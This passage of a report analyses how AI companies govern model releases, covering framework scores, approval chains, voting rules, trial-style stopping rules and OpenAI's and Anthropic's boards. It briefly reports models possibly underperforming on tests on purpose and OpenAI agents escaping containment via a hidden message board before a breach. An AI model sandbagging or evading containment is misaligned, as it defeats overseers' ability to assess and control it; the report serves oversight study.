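| Microsoft | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Unclear | At least one post, the Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Little detail |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board, at least as adviser | Unclear whether the board or the executives | Unclear | The board's four posts |

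### How the frameworks score

The SaferAI researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other three groups, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

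Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

To assess decision-making within governance, the researchers asked whether a company names an owner for each risk, has a management committee dedicated to risk, sets rules for go/no-go decisions, and has procedures for escalating problems. The companies did best on the go/no-go rules, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Most gave much less detail about who owns each risk. Microsoft scored 75% on this, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, and the other nine 25% or less, including seven at 10% or below.

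Dedicated risk committees are rarer still. G42 scored 90% for its governance board, but the median was zero. OpenAI was among the nine companies that scored zero, which the researchers attributed to management structures that were informal or not specific to risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores, did well on different criteria. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned it 90% for advisory committees, compared with 10% for Anthropic. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, a criterion on which OpenAI and seven other companies scored zero.

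Counting which policies mention a topic can hide these differences. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve companies and finds that all of them have some provision for accountability and nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. But their SaferAI scores on governance range from 7% to 49%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its peers on each criterion. For governance, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four groups. One explanation they offer is that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and risk officers, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. Methods for measuring AI risks are less mature, and copying the best practices there would give a score of only 39%. Smaller developers may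 also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI scored only the published frameworks, so a company with good internal practice and a short document would score badly. The criteria also reward having a process more than the quality of that process. OpenAI's 90% for its advisory group, for instance, does not measure how often leadership follows the group's advice. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place overall, although they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

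### A separate board for internal deployment

These approval chains are clearer for public releases than for internal deployment. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only internally if they are significant and represent a substantial increase in capability. Anthropic reviews some internal deployments after the decision to deploy, in its next Risk Report. Neither company routinely requires anyone outside management to approve the internal use of a new model.

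*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, proposes that companies give this decision to a separate board. It argues that companies will have growing incentives to keep their best models to themselves, since a model that can do the work of AI researchers would help its owner pull further ahead. An executive may then face pressure to approve internal use quickly, even though no customer is paying for the model.

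Under the proposal, an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test the model before anyone used it, restrict access to it and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if uncertain, and make the final decision. If it approved the model, the board would also write the rules on which employees and which other AI systems could use it, and for what.

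Stix and colleagues suggest that, after approval, the board could review patterns of internal use every day, audit permissions, and ask the team for updates as the model changes. Automated systems could lock out users who break the rules. Continued oversight makes sense because companies often update internal models, and a model that was safe for a few researchers to use in March may have different abilities and hundreds of users by June.

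The company could appoint independent outside experts to the board. If a model's abilities raised national security concerns, the members could instead come from government agencies. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They acknowledge, however, that an external board's power depends on its final authority, and that others may be able to disband it or overrule its decisions. They cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

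Daily reviews are also a lot to ask of outside experts who have other jobs, and an independent board would still depend on the company's own team for most of its information. If the team missed a problem or played it down, the board would probably approve the model in good faith. The board would help most when the evidence is already in the report and the company's executives have reasons not to act on it.

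### One accountable executive or two signatures

The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that one person is clearly responsible. A chief executive who overrules the safety group cannot later blame a committee, and the company can act quickly when delay is dangerous. The advisers can also be frank because they do not have to agree on a compromise. The weakness is that the same executive is responsible for revenue, chooses the advisers and decides whether they stay.

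How much protection a second signature adds depends on how independent the second signer is. Suppose a chief executive acting alone would wrongly approve 20% of the models the company should hold back. If a second officer has the same error rate and judges each case independently, both would approve such a model 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the officer always follows the chief executive's lead, the figure remains 20%. If the officer follows in half of all cases, it is 12%, the average of 4% and 20%.

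In theory, an adviser can do just as well. The chief executive alone would approve 20% of dangerous models. If an adviser with the same error rate warned against 80% of those, and the chief executive heeded half of the warnings, the approval rate would fall by 8 percentage points, leaving it again at 12%. If the chief executive heeded every warning, the rate would be 4%, the same as with an independent second signature.

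A chief executive who only receives advice on a release can ignore warnings, and may be most tempted to ignore those that would cost the company most. If the release also needs a second person's signature, the chief executive cannot overrule that person, unless they can replace them. How Anthropic appoints and dismisses its officer therefore matters more than the officer's job title, but Anthropic does not disclose this.

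Both arrangements also have drawbacks. If two independent signatories would each wrongly refuse 10% of safe models, the company holds back 19% of its safe models instead of 10%. People may also take less care when they know somebody else is checking. If each signatory's error rate for dangerous models rose from 20% to 30%, and the officer still followed the chief executive half the time, the company would wrongly approve 19.5% of dangerous models, almost as many as the 20% a single signatory would approve at the original error rate.

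At Anthropic, both approvers read the same Risk Report, so an error in its evidence could mislead them both, even if neither pressures the other. The criticism attached to the report helps because it gives them a second view of the evidence. It may be especially valuable when the tests are inconclusive, because the decision then depends more on what the approvers were already inclined to do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

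Many industries separate the people who make decisions and are responsible for the risks, known as the first line, from a second line that advises and challenges them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not establish which line Anthropic's officer belongs to, and version 3.4 of the policy does not make this clear. The officer approves releases, which is first-line work, but also oversees the policy's implementation and receives complaints about breaches of it. An officer who has spent months making sure the safeguards were ready may find it hard to conclude that they are not good enough.

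Either company could strengthen its arrangement without adopting the other's. OpenAI could let the board appoint the advisory group's chair and could disclose each time leadership rejects the group's advice. Anthropic could state that either signatory alone can block a release, and could require the board's consent to remove the officer.

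## Decision rules: thresholds, vetoes, defaults and records

If either of Anthropic's two approvers can block a release, the company will hold back more models than it would if one approval were enough. A company can therefore change which models it releases by changing how it combines its reviewers' judgements, even if the reviewers and the evidence stay the same.

### Combining several judgements

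Two economists studied this effect in organisations that accept or reject projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, start from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and examine how an organisation's structure affects the way these errors combine. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level. In a "polyarchy", one member's approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees of n members that require at least k approvals. If each member independently approves a project with probability p, the committee accepts it with probability

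Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

Suppose three independent reviewers each approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If all three must approve, the company releases 72.9% of safe models (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 2.7% of unsafe ones. If two approvals are enough, it releases 97.2% of safe models and 21.6% of unsafe ones. If one is enough, it releases 99.9% of safe models and 65.7% of unsafe ones. Giving every reviewer a veto blocks nearly all unsafe models, but also more than a quarter of safe ones.

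The best rule depends on how much harm an unsafe release would do. In an example with 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, each safe release counts as a benefit of 1. If the harm from an unsafe release is 9 times that benefit, majority voting is worth 68 in total, unanimity 63 and a single approval 31. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, unanimity is worth 39 and majority voting −126. Majority voting and unanimity are worth the same when the harm is about 11.6 times the benefit.

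Sah and Stiglitz prove a general version of this result. Requiring at least a majority is best if accepting projects at random would lose money on average and reviewers approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. They also point out that reviewing takes time. In the example, three reviewers working in sequence, each seeing only what the previous one approved, would make the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity. The sequential reviewers would average 1.39 reviews for each unsafe model and 2.71 for each safe one, while the committee would need three for every model.

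These calculations assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three simply follow the same summary, they vote the same way, and every rule gives the same result as a single reviewer. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which they follow the summary half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Approvals needed | Independent reviewers | Same summary half the time | Same summary always |
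|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% of safe, 2.7% of unsafe | 81.5% of safe, 16.4% of unsafe | 90% of safe, 30% of unsafe |
| Two of three | 97.2% of safe, 21.6% of unsafe | 93.6% of safe, 25.8% of unsafe | 90% of safe, 30% of unsafe |
| Any one | 99.9% of safe, 65.7% of unsafe | 95.0% of safe, 47.9% of unsafe | 90% of safe, 30% of unsafe |

If the reviewers all relied entirely on the same summary and harm were 99 times the benefit, a unanimity rule would lose the company 216 instead of gaining it 39. The company would do better to release nothing, even though each of its three reviewers would still formally have a veto.

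Reviewers can make the same errors even if they haven't read the same summary. Li and Hai (2026) measured this among AI reviewers in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Their results are relevant here because companies already use AI systems to filter test evidence. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as reviewing code and checking factual claims. Taking the majority of three votes from one model helped very little, because the model mostly repeated its own mistakes. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation between errors still averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

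In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a fixed level as the panel grows:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each reviewer's accuracy, ρ (rho) is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% even for an infinitely large panel, compared with 20% for one reviewer. If the reviewers share more errors on bad cases than on good ones, their unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks.

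Li and Hai reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting by setting the number of approvals according to how serious each kind of error is and allowing for shared mistakes. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the seriousness of errors. An AI company could take that step without measuring how often its approvers make the same mistakes, which would be difficult because release decisions rarely come with a known right answer.

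### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

A company can decide in advance how it will respond to a finding, or it can judge each case as it arises. A fixed rule is harder to bend when a launch date is near, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. But a rule works badly if the threshold is in the wrong place or if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that rules still involve discretion, because people have to define the trigger, measure it and verify that a model has reached it.

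OpenAI's April 2025 framework combines judgement with a fixed rule. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and preset test scores inform that judgement but don't decide it. If a model reaches the highest tier of ability, "Critical", OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's rules were more fixed at first and later left more to judgement. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, the company made if-then commitments to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left the higher levels largely undefined. It also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if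 the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic made its rules more flexible in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because it did not think the science of evaluation could support such a precise figure.

The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It now explains its decisions in Risk Reports and publishes non-binding safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

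Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", particularly in biology. They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but this had mostly not happened.

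A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

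Ambiguity alone does not seem a sufficient reason to abandon the if-then rules, since Anthropic had handled doubtful cases by applying the stricter safeguards. This became a problem when the company could not build those safeguards, because doubt about a model could then have forced a pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

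Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he accepts that the earlier policy easily gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", but points out that Anthropic could always revise it. Critics answered that the company's staff had encouraged this impression, and one commenter on the copy of the post on LessWrong, an online forum, recalled employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment to which people should hold the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

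Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had called the policy empty before it changed.

Williams and Freund were also negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't fulfil, and they value the explanations in the Risk Reports. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have set Anthropic back and visibly signaled danger, while a report justifying deployment despite unacceptable risk would attract less attention. They suggest easy commitments that Anthropic could still make alone,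 such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Thresholds are still hard to define under the new approach. Anthropic set a new threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, then revised it in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress is steady overall, even if that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may well be improvements, but a threshold that Anthropic changes twice in five months does little to bind the company.

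### What competitors do

Both companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. In 2023, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy broadened this exception, so that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the risk in that case. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

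Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict commitments that it could relax if others were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

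The promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. They also require strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The promise to match careful competitors does not take effect if even one competitor has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess.

OpenAI's 2025 clause resembles Anthropic's older exception but has tighter conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim.

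Staying ahead of the least careful developer is a weak limit, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards each time that developer did. The condition on overall risk matters more, but it is hard to apply to several companies at once. If five developers each add one percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe, each may consider its own contribution small, but together they add five points. Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use the exception, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

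### When the answer is unclear

A company also needs a default, a rule for what happens if a test is inconclusive or a reviewer never answers. Suppose tests are inconclusive for 40 models, four of which are dangerous. A default of releasing them would let out all four dangerous models, while a default of holding them would stop those four but also hold back 36 harmless ones. Holding is better on average if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

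The default also affects how hard people try to resolve an open question. A company eager to launch has little reason to finish a test if an unfinished one counts as a pass. Counting it as a failure gives the company a strong reason to pay for better tests, but may hold up a useful model indefinitely over a question that nobody can resolve.

Anthropic chose a cautious default in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025. Staff had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having crossed that threshold, apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed stronger ones. If the company could not show that the safeguards were adequate, it would restrict deployment. Temporary measures might include blocking some answers, and if these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it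 with a less capable one. If it could not secure the model against theft, it would delete the weights.

So when Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed, it usually released the model with stronger safeguards, which it found practical to build, rather than holding the model back. This is often better than either holding a model back or releasing it without the stronger safeguards, but only if the safeguards work. Under version 3.4, the lack of a strong safety argument no longer automatically holds back a release, except where the promises about competitors apply. In other cases, the approvers decide whether the case for going ahead is good enough.

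Only some of OpenAI's defaults favor caution. If a model may be deliberately underperforming on a test, staff should work around this or assume a cautious upper limit for its true ability. If a model has reached the "High" tier, the company will not deploy it until the safeguards are sufficient. But leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the group's silence does not hold up a release.

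### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has a more mature way to combine fixed rules with judgement. In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee examines the results during the trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company, normally does not see which group of patients is doing better. The committee follows a written charter and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the decision.

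Repeated checks raise the chance of a false finding. If a treatment has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% test at each of five checks, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. The boundaries apply to the z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For five equally spaced checks, the boundary at check k is about 2.04 × √(5/k), which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%.

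| Look | Share of data collected | Z-score needed | Equivalent two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A z-score of 2.4 at the third look would pass an ordinary 5% test, but it is below the boundary of 2.63, so the committee would normally recommend continuing. The committee may still recommend continuing after the results cross a boundary, for example to learn more about side effects, or stopping earlier because patients are being harmed. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare a benefit.

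As in the trials, OpenAI has an expert group recommend and someone else decide. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group, can see the same evidence, and has no preset boundary for the release itself. A company could follow the trials more closely by requiring much stronger evidence to release a model after two weeks of testing than after a full programme.

The comparison has limits. A trial usually has one main outcome, a control group and a treatment that stays the same, so statisticians can calculate the chance of a false finding. AI developers keep changing their models between tests, and they are trying to prevent disasters that they cannot observe in a trial. They could decide in advance what evidence to require, but they could not yet give it an error rate as reliable as the 5% used in trials.

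### Recording who decided

Preset rules are easier to enforce if a company records how it applied them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record for every consequential decision, including earlier decisions that shape a release, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The record would name who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. It would also show whether the company could still stop or undo the decision and, later, what happened as a result.

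Staff would have to log any challenge before the company acted, and record whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, while the challenger's name would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. A company might stop many projects because its reviewers are vigilant, or because it let too many bad ones get that far.

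They also want every AI agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. The agent would stop on that date unless someone renewed it, so forgotten agents would no longer run indefinitely.

To show whether reviewers are keeping up, companies would publish two figures for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it knew in advance. Suppose a company takes six months to build one model, three months for the next and six weeks for the one after, while each review takes two months. By the third model, the company can build faster than the reviewers can check. Unresolved findings might then be piling up, so companies would also commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next step.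 The gap would not prove that the model was unsafe, since the length of a review does not determine its quality.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate these figures, for instance by starting the building clock late. They propose that an independent supervisor eventually keep both clocks. The supervisor's team would work inside the company but be paid from a pooled fund, so no company would pay its own supervisors directly. The supervisor could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models and the use of autonomous agents outside isolated test environments. Companies would grant these powers by contract, and the powers would take effect only once enough companies had signed, so that the first to join would not be bound alone. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them a stake in the idea.

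A record changes little if nothing happens to a person who ignores a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point ("if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration") and propose that a serious failure should trigger a public review, which could lead to corrections or sanctions. The review would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, because punishing every bad outcome would encourage people to choose whatever was easiest to defend. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

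For now, they ask companies only to publish their records, their two figures and their rules, and publication by itself brings no penalty. Anthropic's experience suggests that it can still have some effect. The company says its original policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, and any breach would have been embarrassing. But when the later commitments looked too burdensome to meet alone, Anthropic was free to rewrite them.

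## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

A board of directors can demand evidence, reverse a decision to release a model, insist on stronger safeguards, or replace the chief executive. It can also approve changes to a safety policy, as Anthropic's board does. But most directors work part-time and get their information from the managers they oversee, so even a board with full legal authority may stop very little.

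Giving a board better information can prevent far more dangerous releases than making it more willing to act. Suppose managers are about to release 100 models that they should hold back. If the board hears enough about half of them, recognises the danger in 80% of those, and acts on 90% of the dangers it recognises, it stops 36 releases. If it acted every time, it would stop 40. If it heard enough about 90 of the models and still acted 90% of the time, it would stop about 65.

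### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed him, later testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year.

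The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. An AI company depends on skilled people who can easily find other jobs. If enough of them side with the chief executive, the directors may be left in charge of a company that can no longer do its work. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists employees' threats to leave among the pressures that could make a company heed its ethics board, but at OpenAI pressure from employees worked against the board of directors.

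The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a release, because the directors were trying to remove a leader. Staff who would fight for their chief executive might accept a delay of a few weeks to one model. A board can also stop a release without dismissing anyone if the executives comply. If they refuse, the board's last resort is to dismiss them, and both sides know that the last attempt failed.

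### From reversing decisions to halting releases

A month after the crisis, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It allowed the board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Staff would send the board a monthly report on risks and possible protective measures, and the board would receive other relevant documents without having to ask for them.

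A board's right to reverse decisions is most useful if the board learns of a decision before the launch. The framework did not set a waiting period between the decision and the launch, so the directors might have had to act very quickly or withdraw a model people were already using.

In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which could only make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), and five senior employees responsible for safety, security and research. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman and the employees were helping to judge their own work.

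That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

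The committee's current powers come largely from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments.

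Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. It can require stronger safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power matters because tests can miss dangers and the company writes the thresholds. On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

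The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The chair therefore does not have to wait for executives to prepare a separate briefing, although executives still decide much of what reaches the board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, as well as the power to halt releases. If the committee has not decided in time, a release that needs its approval has to wait, but one it can only halt goes ahead. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

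California also gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no notice period and gives the state no veto. For some other changes, such as a change of control of the company, OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice.

### How OpenAI's committee has used its powers

Kolter still chairs the committee, and a 2026 profile by Inside Philanthropy lists Nakasone as a member. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment without listing the whole committee, so it is unclear whether D'Angelo and Seligman are still members.

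Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective.

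The best public evidence that the committee uses its authority comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

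Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor the restructuring, quoted this testimony in a September update and called it encouraging. They added that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the committee held back a dangerous model for months or asked for a few more days to read a report. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

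The testimony weakens one earlier criticism. When the restructuring was announced, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal requests for delay are some evidence that it has, at least on the timing of releases.

Not For Private Gain also questions whether the committee has enough time and help. All its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the for-profit company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

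Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for a team of analysts to read test results for the committee. Employees on loan from the company might be reluctant to criticise their managers, so the committee would probably also need some staff of its own.

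Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the failures to contain OpenAI's agents that preceded the Hugging Face incident. The committee relied on briefings from company leaders, and even the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the agents' message board in early July, so the committee probably was too. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation. That may improve the company's response, but the committee could have prevented the breach only if it had heard about the problem sooner.

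### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has two bodies above its chief executive: a board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's main power is over the board's membership. The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, published during the OpenAI crisis, described it as having the power to elect new directors to a gradually expanding board. The trust can choose directors who take safety seriously, but electing a director will not stop a model due for release next week.

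In ordinary release decisions, the trust and the board receive the Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. The board could presumably intervene using its general authority over the company, but Anthropic's policy includes no procedure for this.

When a marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must instead both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block the decision by withholding consent. Requiring their approval is sensible here because every developer can point to its competitors at the same time, and executives under commercial pressure have an obvious reason to find the argument convincing. Anthropic must also explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

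The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If the two executives decide this, they also decide whether they need anyone else's consent. They could honestly say that a decision rests mainly on a model's benefits, with competitors' models as a supporting point, and so avoid the requirement. The trust could guard against this by making its own judgement each time it receives a report, but the policy gives it no stated power to insist on a vote.

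Another weakness is that the board and the trust may vote on a Risk Report weeks or months after Anthropic has released the model, because the report covers models that are already public. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw the model if they refused consent. Their consent would be a stronger check if Anthropic needed it before release.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Executives can still propose reviewers, but they now need the trust's approval to appoint them. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on its models, test results and safeguards.

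Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes the full review will eventually be finished before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, trustees voting on a marginal risk argument may need to wait for the reviewers' comments. They can do so because the policy sets no deadline for their approval, although executives may press them to vote sooner.

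The board gets some information about safety problems that Anthropic does not promise the trust. The company gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those it could not substantiate. It must also notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

### How independent the overseers are

Schuett and colleagues wrote about advisory and oversight bodies in general, but most of the weaknesses they describe could also affect a board committee or a trust. They think an ethics board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, because a company that appoints them can gradually change the board's direction. They also argue that nobody should be able to remove members because of the substance of their decisions, and that removal should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach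 of the board's code of conduct.

The public terms for OpenAI's committee do not include such a protection. The memorandum does not cover how the Foundation chooses its directors or who can remove them from the committee. It also does not guarantee Kolter's position as chair after the restructuring. The chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the for-profit company's board, and only Kolter and Christiano currently qualify.

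The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, sit on both boards, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The committee that can overrule Altman is part of a board he sits on. Two directors appointed in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

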